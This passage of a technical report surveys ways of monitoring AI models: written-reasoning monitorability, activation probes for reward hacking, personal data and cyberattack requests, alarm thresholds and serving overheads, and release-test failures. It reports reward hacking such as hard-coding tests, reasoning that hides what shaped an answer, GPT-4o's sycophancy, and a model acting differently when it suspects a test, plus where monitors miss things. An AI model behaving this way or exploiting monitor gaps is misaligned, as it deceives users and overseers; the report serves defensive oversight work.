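### Whether the reasoning explains the work

The argument for trusting written reasoning is that models need it for hard tasks. A model does limited computation for each token, so on a hard task it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Training rewards the final answer, which favours reasoning that helps to reach it. An agent that needs to plan how to get round a difficult test will therefore tend to do so in the text, where a monitor can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and others, recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other methods, though it considers the approach imperfect and possibly fragile.

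Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), object to treating such text as an explanation. They call it faithful only if its steps are sound, the steps affect the result, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer, and the text includes everything relevant that influenced the answer. In their example, a model calculates the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. If the prompt contains the false hint that these add up to 32, the model may copy the 32 into its last step and never mention the hint.

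Experiments have found many cases where a model's written reasoning omits something that affected its answer. When researchers put a suggested answer into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged its influence about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other models made an error in one step, such as calculating a hypotenuse as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change, so the correction must have happened outside the written reasoning. Yet Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning presented it as a way to interpret the model.

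The position paper is about tasks that usually take some working out, such as devising a workaround for a failing test, while most of the experiments that Barez and colleagues cite are about hints and other small influences. A model can copy a hint, or let a name tip a close hiring decision, without working anything out, so neither influence has to appear in its written reasoning. The two sides don't disagree much in practice, because Barez and colleagues would keep using written reasoning for communication and only want other evidence before anyone relies on it.

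There is still dispute over how many of an agent's failures require it to write out its reasoning, and the answer changes as models improve. With its reasoning switched off, Astra could still do far more tasks than earlier models. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Sol's successors may need no written planning for a workaround that took Sol a page of it.

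Written reasoning that mentions a shortcut therefore gives an operator strong evidence of a problem. If it contains a plan to hard-code three dates, for example, someone should look at the code. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the agent did the job properly, because the agent may have taken a shortcut without needing to write it down.

Some operators can't read an agent's reasoning. Even Apollo had no access to Sol's, and had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of an older model. Without the reasoning, an operator has only the agent's actions and outputs, and OpenAI points out that it is often impossible to tell from these whether a failure was deliberate or an honest mistake. This is a serious limitation for anyone studying an agent's intentions, but a smaller one for the company with the broken date function, which needs to repair it either way. Running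 the function on dates the agent never saw would show whether it works.

### AISI's assessment in December 2026

AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability more broadly than OpenAI does, as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, using its actions, its outputs or any other available evidence. The definition covers mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. AISI says many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, and it expects that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

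Some data support that expectation. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring depends on during AISI's pre-release tests of leading models. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had predicted in May. This evidence is more persuasive than OpenAI's results alone because it comes from a government body that doesn't sell models.

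The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output, as measured by mutual information (how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output). The reward involves no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. In models without such damage, monitors and probes also became better at predicting unsafe responses. Only a company that trains models can use this method, and reasoning that predicts the output well could still omit a hint that influenced both.

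### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

OpenAI is now investigating methods that read a model's activations instead of its text. Goodfire, which sells such monitors and has supplied probes to the Japanese company Rakuten, has built some for reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) first measures how common the behaviour is. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents.

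Those rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include an agent that copies a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem itself, which is clearly a failure. They also include agents that recognise an evaluation or reason about hidden tests, and an agent can do either and still deliver honest work. The rates therefore don't mean that half of an operator's coding jobs will be fraudulent.

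To find an internal signal, the researchers averaged the activations for each of two groups of simple synthetic code examples and took the difference, much as Lee and colleagues did for true and false answers. The difference is a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking.

The researchers then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most strongly activate the same direction. One was about manufacturers that design computers to do well in speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about a system that converted aerial photographs into street maps and cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent the general idea of gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the training set.

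A direction that responds to articles about cheating might also raise false alarms when an agent honestly reviews a colleague's code for cheating or writes software to detect fraud. Operators should include jobs like these when they test such a probe. The evidence shows that a signal accompanies the behaviour, which is enough for an alarm but doesn't establish what models "know", as Goodfire's title puts it.

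Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that LLM monitors miss when they read the reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond the data they were trained on. If that holds on other companies' traffic, probes would cover what a monitor can't read in Astra's short reasoning, because a probe doesn't need the agent to write anything down. An operator choosing between the two would also want to know how many cases the LLM monitor catches and the probe misses. OpenAI considers the methods complementary, and an operator that hosts its own model has little reason to choose only one, since a probe adds so little computation.

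Goodfire also calls LLM judges "slow and prohibitively expensive" at scale, and mentions an investigation at Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts. But OpenAI pays for an LLM judge on all of Astra's tool-using traffic, so the cost isn't prohibitive for everyone. A smaller operator could run a probe on everything and send only the flagged runs to an LLM judge, which would read the reasoning and the code.

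The judge would have many false flags to review, because detectors are less precise in production than on benchmarks where cheating is common. With the error rates assumed earlier for a hallucination detector, about 95% of a probe's flags are correct when half the runs are bad, but only about 15% are correct when 1% of runs are bad.

Long jobs make false alarms more likely if the software stops an agent at the first suspicious token. If the probe wrongly flags one token in 100,000 and its errors are independent, an honest run of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The operator would do better to require several high scores close together or to judge the run as a whole, though either would delay the warning.

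Goodfire proposes using flags from many runs, rather than judging single runs, to find broken or impossible tasks so that developers can repair them before training on them. An agent that can't succeed honestly has a strong incentive to cheat, so frequent flags on one task may mean the task is at fault. Similarly, a company whose agent is repeatedly flagged on the same repository could first check whether the tests there can be passed.

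## Probes on live traffic at Rakuten and Google

Two companies have documented probes that check their users' messages. Rakuten, the Japanese technology group that buys monitors from Goodfire, looks for personal data, and Google looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. Neither company uses these probes to detect hallucination or bias. But an operator who wants to catch invented dates in live traffic faces many of the same problems with training data, long texts and computing costs.

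### A second model that only reads

Rakuten has more than 44 million monthly active users in Japan, and some of them type names or addresses into messages to its AI agents. The company wanted to remove these details before other systems processed the messages. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025, lists the requirements for a detector: it had to be light enough to check every message, work in English and Japanese, and miss as few personal details as possible.

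The probe uses activations from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes the same message in parallel with the model that answers the user. Goodfire calls the smaller model a sidecar. Because the probe doesn't need the main model's activations, an operator who rents its main model can also use this design, though it requires an extra pass through the sidecar.

The software handles each message in four steps:

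1. Split the text into chunks of at most 128 tokens. Activations tend to grow over a long text, which can confuse a probe trained on short ones.
2. Run Llama on each chunk and record the activations h for every token at layer 12 of the network.
3. Convert h into features z with a sparse autoencoder.
4. Have a classifier label each token as part of a personal name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

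As formulas, the last two steps are:

z = TopK(W h), p = classifier(z)

For each token, h contains 4,096 numbers. The matrix W has one row of weights for each of 32,768 features, so W h gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the highest scores across the whole chunk and sets the rest to zero, so a token inside an address can keep more features than a comma. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The probe doesn't need the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds h.

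Labelling each token lets the software remove a phone number and leave the rest of the message intact. Goodfire trained the classifier only on synthetic examples written by an LLM, to avoid exposing customers' data. The real messages in the final test varied more in format and length than the synthetic ones and contained a different mix of personal data.

### The 96% result and its baselines

The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%. The same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire simply prompted it to find the personal data. With precision P and recall R, the score is:

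F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector with 96% precision and 96% recall has an F1 score of 96%, but so does one with perfect precision that misses 7.7% of the personal data. Recall is therefore more useful than F1 for Rakuten, which cared most about misses.

The gap between 96% and 51% overstates the benefit of reading activations, because the probe was trained on labelled examples while the judge was given only instructions. Goodfire also ran a fairer comparison with DeBERTa, a considerably smaller text model that it fine-tuned for the task. DeBERTa's recall equalled the SAE probe's when a detection had to match the exact start and end of each name or address, and was higher when marking half of the tokens was enough.

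Goodfire's main argument for probes is that they are easier to update when the rules change. Once the second model is running, adding a probe takes almost no computation and doesn't affect the existing probes, whereas retraining a text classifier to find something new can make it worse at its old task. This is a good argument for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but a company with one rule could reasonably choose the text classifier.

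Among LLM judges with comparable accuracy, GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much as the probe and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. (Goodfire's customer story about the same project gives the lower figure as 15 times.) The saving comes from using a small model that writes no text, so a plain probe on Llama's activations would save just as much. Goodfire published no error rates for the period after launch.

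### Why sparse autoencoders helped here

SAE probes lost less accuracy than plain probes when moved from synthetic to real messages. This surprised Goodfire, because earlier research had suggested the opposite. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data, and they gave basic SAE research a lower priority as a result. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that SAEs did better on some datasets, but that adding them to simpler methods brought no consistent gain. Tatsat and Shater's monitor at Barclays also predicted better from raw activations.

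Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference. The gap between synthetic and real messages may have been unusually large, the SAE had fewer features than most, and the probe labelled single tokens, whereas earlier studies labelled whole prompts. Language may also matter. On synthetic data, SAE probes beat plain probes in Japanese and mixed-language text but not in English-only text, although the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE.

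*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the positive and negative results need not contradict each other, because the studies differed in how they combined tokens, selected features and built baselines. In one study it reviews, the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank when the plain probe could also learn which tokens to weight most. Goodfire included such probes, and they performed better on real messages than its other plain probes but not as well as the SAE probe.

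SAE features could also help engineers check that a probe relies on sensible evidence. Goodfire says the features were "very interpretable" but has not published them. However, SAEs can learn the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data built from known features. Three of four leading types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. A filter can still work well with the wrong features, but an auditor who reads their names as the reason for a flag may be misled.

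### Short signals in long prompts

Google's probes read the activations of the Gemini model that serves the user, so they don't need a second model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and their findings shaped the probes Google now runs in its public products. Their published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

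The simplest design scores every token and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ contains the activations for token j, and w contains the learned weights. A score above zero might count as a flag. Averaging works for short prompts, but in long ones the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones.

Suppose a harmful request contains ten consecutive tokens that score +6 each, and every other token scores −1. The table compares the average with two alternatives, the highest single token and the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens:

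| Input | Average | Highest token | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-token prompt with the request | +0.4 | +6 | +6 |
| 10,000 tokens of code with the request | −0.993 | +6 | +6 |
| 10,000 tokens of harmless code | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The same harmless code with one odd token at +6 | −0.9993 | +6 | −0.3 |

Averaging is enough to detect the request in the short prompt. In the long prompt, the average differs from that of harmless code by only 0.007, which normal variation between prompts would hide. Google's long, harmless test prompts, which surround a coding question with whole software repositories, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

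MultiMax, one of the designs that Kramár and colleagues introduced, uses the highest tokens:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

A small neural network first turns each token's activations into yⱼ. Each vₕ is a list of learned weights, called a head, which can respond to a different sign of an attack. Each head uses only its highest-scoring token. *Speculative Probing* (2026), which uses MultiMax as a baseline, points out that one highly relevant token can therefore trigger a head no matter how many irrelevant tokens surround it.

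The weakness is in the last row of the table. A prompt of a million tokens offers a million chances for a harmless token to score high. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. These are some of their results:

| Method | Short harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
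|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Average with learned weights (attention probe) | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Highest ten-token window (chosen) | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

A MultiMax probe with twice as many heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, so this design needs testing on ordinary long inputs.

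All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts as well cut the share of long attacks it missed to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. With the window design, Google got most of that benefit without the extra compute.

The judge missed 13.5% of conversations that become harmful over several turns, while the chosen probe missed 26.3%. The probe may miss more because the evidence is spread over several messages that each look harmless, and a ten-token window can't combine them. Neither probes nor LLM judges reliably stop people who disguise their requests.

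### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining the probe with the judge in a cascade, which has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt counts as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, it counts as an attack.
- If the score is in between, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and decides.

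To set the thresholds, they started from a system that sends every prompt to Flash. They then let the probe decide the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, always widening whichever of these two ranges added less error per Flash call avoided. Up to a point the total error fell, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong.

The resulting cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error is a weighted average in which flagging an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for lower error. The probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as an LLM judge. Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge gave worse results than using Flash at every level of spending.

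Kramár and colleagues give two figures for the share of prompts that reach Flash: 8% in their main results and about 3% in an appendix, apparently for the same setting. If every prompt cost the same to judge, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, and sending 3% would cost about a thirty-third. A fiftieth is possible only if the uncertain prompts are shorter than average or that figure comes from a different setting. An operator should measure this share on its own traffic before budgeting for a cascade.

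*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same arrangement beyond cyberattacks, for conversations that could lead to serious harm. The researchers trained their probes on synthetic data. On real conversations, the probes performed about as well as medium-sized LLM monitors and needed about a millionth of the computation.

### Thresholds that hold on new traffic

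A cascade depends on its thresholds, and a probe with a high AUROC may have no useful threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92. Gao set the threshold in advance so that false alarms would occur in at most 5% of cases, each consisting of ten attempts at a task. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

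Thresholds can also produce more false alarms than intended. Gao set the thresholds of two related monitors to allow 10% false alarms, but the monitors produced 19% and 20% on the test cases. This was a small test of one model with 7 billion parameters. On two other tasks, monitors that combined activations with text caught 64% and 72% of the bad cases when their thresholds were set to allow 5% false alarms.

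Certifying a threshold takes a minimum number of harmless examples. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than α, an operator needs m independent examples, where

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

This gives a minimum of 59 examples for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, with the threshold set at the highest score among them. The examples also have to resemble future traffic, so the guarantee no longer holds when a new group of customers arrives.

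Confirmed bad examples are usually much scarcer. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten real cases. Using all the available harmless examples generally worked better than using equal numbers of harmless and bad ones. For spam, using an LLM to double or triple the number of examples improved the probes about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, probably because they had learned the LLM's style.

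### Using these designs for hallucination and bias

Token labelling carries over directly to hallucination detection, where entity probes already use it. Taking the highest score also helps, at least with some models. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors on long answers, with a median of about 740 tokens, in which a tenth or more of the checked entities might be unsupported. Methods that combined many tokens beat probes that read a single fixed position. Taking the highest score worked best on Llama-3.1-8B but only tied with averaging on the 70B version. The benefit was smaller than in Google's result, as expected for text that is a thousand times shorter and contains several errors.

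Synthetic training data is riskier for probes that detect hallucinations than for probes that detect addresses. An invented address has the same form as a real one, so it makes a good training example. The pilot by Lee and colleagues suggested that prepared false answers are less useful, so engineers should label answers that the model itself has written.

A second model is also an easier fit for Rakuten's task than for checking facts, because a phone number appears in the text itself, while checking a date requires information from outside it. The entity probes still worked on other models' answers, but a small model reading an answer may lack the facts that the larger model got wrong when generating it.

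A cascade makes sense for hallucination if the second check has better evidence than the first. An LLM can recognise a request for help with a cyberattack by reading it, but it usually needs a search tool to recognise a false citation. Errors that the model confidently recalls may score below the lower threshold and never reach the search, so operators would still have to check a sample of the answers that the probe cleared.

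These probes help very little with bias, because no single token reveals it. A personal-data filter could remove names from résumés, but not the other cues to race that Karvonen and Marks found, so paired tests are still the better tool.

Probes could also save money on unreliable agents by stopping runs that are likely to fail. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) gives a formula for the number of runs after which such a monitor has paid for itself:

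N = C_data / (s C̄ − C_mon)

C_data is the one-time cost of collecting examples and training the probe, C̄ is the average cost of a run, s is the share of that cost the monitor saves, and C_mon is the cost of monitoring a run. Suppose C_data equals the cost of generating 50 million tokens, an average run uses 100,000 tokens, and the monitor saves 10% of those but costs the equivalent of 500 tokens per run. The net saving is 9,500 tokens per run, so the monitor breaks even after 50,000,000 / 9,500, or about 5,300 runs. If monitoring a run costs more than it saves, the monitor never breaks even.

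### Connecting a probe to a busy server

Reading activations is easy in a laboratory, where a model handles one text at a time. A commercial server may process 300 tokens of one customer's new prompt in the same step as the next token for each of 40 other customers, with all their activations in one table. Customers join and leave between steps, so the same row may belong to a different customer each time. A monitor that matches a row to the wrong customer could stop the wrong answer.

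*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents open-source software that connects probes to vLLM, a widely used program for serving LLMs. At every step, the software tracks which request and position each row belongs to. It also handles models for which vLLM stores a layer's output in two parts. A simple connection would read only one part, and the probe would then produce scores from the wrong numbers without any error message.

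Batching also changes the activations slightly, through the same rounding differences that can alter a model's answers. In a separate study, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Khatri trained 768 probes on sentiment and spam and compared their classifications across batch sizes and number formats. On prompts, only 0.076% of classifications changed. On generated text, 12.9% changed when the two runs had produced different tokens. The probes themselves are therefore stable, but a flag may not reappear when an operator regenerates the answer.

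Undercurrent can run a probe inline or in the background. An inline probe has to finish before the server continues, so it can stop an answer. In vLLM, at least one more token usually follows, because the server checks for cancelled requests only between steps. The delay per step is roughly

delay = Σ m × (time to copy the activations + time to run the probe)

where m is the number of activations that a probe reads in that step and the sum runs over all inline probes. A background probe takes activations from a queue and reports later. A filter for personal data has to run inline, because the next system must not receive the data. For highlighting doubtful dates on a screen, a short delay does no harm.

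### When the probe fails

A probe can crash or take too long. With Undercurrent, the operator can set a time limit for inline probes and choose whether an answer continues unchecked (failing open) or stops (failing closed) when a probe exceeds it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer. By that standard, most hallucination probes should fail open and Rakuten's filter should fail closed.

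Operators should count unchecked answers separately from answers that passed, or a broken probe that fails open will look like an improvement.

A time limit also causes delays. If a probe keeps timing out, the server waits for the full limit at every token, and in vLLM this holds up all the customers in the batch. After five failures in a row, Undercurrent logs a warning and switches the probe to its default mode. In that mode, according to Khatri's description, the server waits as long as the probe takes. A probe that is slow but still working could then delay answers even more, so operators should test this case before launch.

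Background probes can fall behind as well. Khatri tested one that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model took to generate each token. When the queue could discard activations, the model kept its speed but the probe missed about half of the tokens. When the queue had to keep everything, the model generated 53% fewer tokens per second. Discarding activations is acceptable for a signal that lasts many tokens, but the probe could miss an error such as a wrong year, which may appear in only one token.

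### Measured overheads

Khatri's timings come from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, running on a laptop without a GPU. Running eight small neural-network probes inline added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%. On a GPU the model would run much faster, so the same delay would be a larger share of the total.

To save time on GPUs, servers record the sequence of operations for a step and replay it, but Undercurrent's connection to vLLM works only with this recording turned off. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports the delay from two research tools that also prevent replay. When modifying a single layer, NNsight increased the average time between tokens by 154% and TransformerLens by 443%. OrigaMI, which builds the extra operations into the recording, increased it by 1.2%.

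| What ran | Model and hardware | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Eight inline probes (Khatri) | GPT-2, laptop processor | 2.7% more time per token |
| Copying one layer's activations, without a probe (Gao) | Qwen2.5-7B, batches of eight | 0.067% more time |
| Nine monitoring and steering programs, one at a time (Blum and colleagues) | Four models, A100 GPUs | 1.84% fewer tokens per second on average |
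| SAE on one layer (Blum and colleagues) | Four models, A100 GPUs | 2.6–9.1% more time per token |
| SAEs on five layers (Blum and colleagues) | Four models, A100 GPUs | 13.5–42.8% more time per token |

A hallucination probe on a single layer was among the least computationally demanding of the nine programs. SAEs need far more computation because they calculate tens of thousands of features for every token. Rakuten runs the SAE on the second model to avoid slowing the main one.

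SAEs also use memory that the server needs for customer requests. Five SAEs on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. When Blum and colleagues turned them off and freed that memory, the server could handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

OrigaMI can switch a probe on or off within microseconds, while restarting the server takes 28 to 60 seconds and interrupts every answer in progress. Switching SAEs back on takes more work because the server has to reclaim their memory. In the test, this interrupted 15 requests while the others continued. An operator could therefore run a plain probe all the time and turn on the SAEs only to investigate a rise in flags.

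## Failures that release tests missed, and an audit that read the model's internals

A probe on live traffic can catch a failure only after a user has encountered it. Developers run release evaluations to find failures earlier, but in 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had faults that reached the public despite their tests. OpenAI's fault was a change in the model's character, while Anthropic's came from servers that ran unchanged models incorrectly. In 2026 Anthropic described an audit in which researchers translated an unreleased model's activations into text.

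### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model used by ChatGPT, with an updated version. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

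The update had gone through four kinds of test:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who got the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Long hands-on conversations | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
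| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no launch test measured it and nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for it. The company therefore had to weigh good test scores against a few testers' unease. It relied on the scores and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

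The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a new training reward. That reward was one of several changes in the update that had each seemed beneficial separately. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

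Monitoring caught the fault within days. Staff watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not specify which signal convinced staff, so the incident is poor evidence that any one of them is effective on its own.

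Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch at OpenAI, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. OpenAI had previously used its hallucination and deception evaluations mostly to track progress. The company also promised to include sycophancy in its launch tests, add an optional early-access phase, and announce even subtle updates.

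### Persona vectors

A few months later, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published a way to measure this kind of change in a model's activations. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, finds a direction for a character trait from its name and a short description. An LLM first writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as one to flatter the user and one to be candid, and a set of questions. The tested model answers the questions under both instructions, and a judge model discards answers that didn't follow them. The persona vector v is the difference between the two groups' average activations, as with Karvonen and Marks's direction for race. New activations h then get the score

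score = (h · v) / |v|

where |v| is the length of v. The researchers tested vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

In one test, the researchers computed the score at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The score correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer then showed the trait. Most of this correlation came from differences between prompts that openly encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. The correlation was weaker among prompts of the same type, and the researchers warn that the score may be less reliable for subtle changes in live use.

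In another test, closer to the GPT-4o case, the researchers fine-tuned the models on various datasets, some with deliberately flawed answers, and measured how far the average activations moved along each vector. This movement had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in the matching trait, so it accounted for 58% to 94% of the variation (the correlation squared). But vectors for other traits also had correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so a rise in the sycophancy score may partly reflect some other deterioration. The vectors can also score training data before fine-tuning, by comparing the answers in a dataset with those the model would naturally give.

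Nobody has published a test of persona vectors on the GPT-4o update, so we can only infer whether they would have helped. OpenAI could have run the old and new versions on the same prompts and compared their sycophancy scores. It could also have scored the highly rated answers before training on them. But someone would first have had to think of sycophancy, and that person could have written an ordinary test for it and had an LLM judge grade the answers. That would probably have been enough to catch a change this noticeable. The vector's advantage over such a test is that it adds so little computation that a developer can run it on all training data and live traffic. Even then, OpenAI would have had to weigh a worrying score against the same good A/B results that outweighed the expert testers' concerns.

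### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and early September 2025, Claude's answers got worse because of three faults in the software that serves the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

| Fault | Models affected | Published share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| A router sent ordinary requests to servers configured for very long prompts | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
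| A misconfiguration gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | None |
| A compiler bug sometimes made the software drop the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, from late August; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | None |

The 0.8% understates how many people the routing fault affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the degraded service could last a whole conversation. The shares were much smaller on other companies' platforms, at most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

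The compiler bug affected how the software chose the next token. The software sorts the candidates by probability across several chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the chips could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped. Engineers had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens could return completely wrong ones, depending on the batch size and the model's configuration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

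### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked answers by hand and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong token in the middle of a solution can waste a customer's time even if the final answer is correct. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

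An average over all requests is a very blunt tool for a fault this rare. Suppose, with invented quality figures, that Sonnet 4 answers 80% of requests well on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about n graded answers from each group, where

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

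| Comparison | Fall in quality | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, before and after 0.8% go astray | 0.08 points | 3.9 million |
| All requests, before and after 16% go astray | 1.6 points | 10,100 |
| Right servers against wrong servers | 10 points | 290 |

Sorting the answers by server makes the fault easy to find, but only someone who already suspects the servers would think to do it. A benchmark that bypasses the production router would never trigger the fault. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and has developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It has also developed a deployment test for unexpected characters, because the second fault had put Thai or Chinese text into some English answers.

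Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like ordinary variation, and the company didn't investigate until late August. A routine change to how requests were shared among servers misrouted more of them, and complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the two. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. By 12 September they had fixes or rollbacks in place for all three causes, according to Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

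Could an explanation method have found these faults sooner? No published test covers this, but the way each fault worked suggests that it would have helped little:

- For the routing fault, a hallucination or quality score sorted by server might have shown a difference. So might any other quality measure sorted the same way, and a log of which server handled each request would have shown the misrouting without a model.
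- For the misconfiguration, a filter for foreign characters and a check for syntax errors in code would have caught the typical symptoms.
- For the compiler bug, the model's activations could be perfectly normal at the moment when the software dropped the right token. A probe would have had nothing to detect until the model read its own bad token at the next step. Comparing the choice with a slower, exact calculation would be a more direct test.

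Probes could help with the privacy problem, though. A server can use a probe to score each answer and pass on only the score, the time and the server's name. Engineers could then look for a cluster of bad answers without reading anyone's conversation, although they would still need examples to find the cause.

### When the model recognises the test

A release test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports from the model's system card that the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but that its output mentioned a possible test in more than 80% of them.

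Researchers looked for directions in the activations that represented this suspicion. They found one by comparing a sentence that introduced a scenario as fictional with one that introduced it as real. When they steered the model away from such directions, its outputs expressed less suspicion and it sometimes misbehaved. The misbehaviour rate was between 0% and 5% in most settings, but reached up to 8% or 9% in some. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the misbehaviour was not just a result of disrupting the model's activations.

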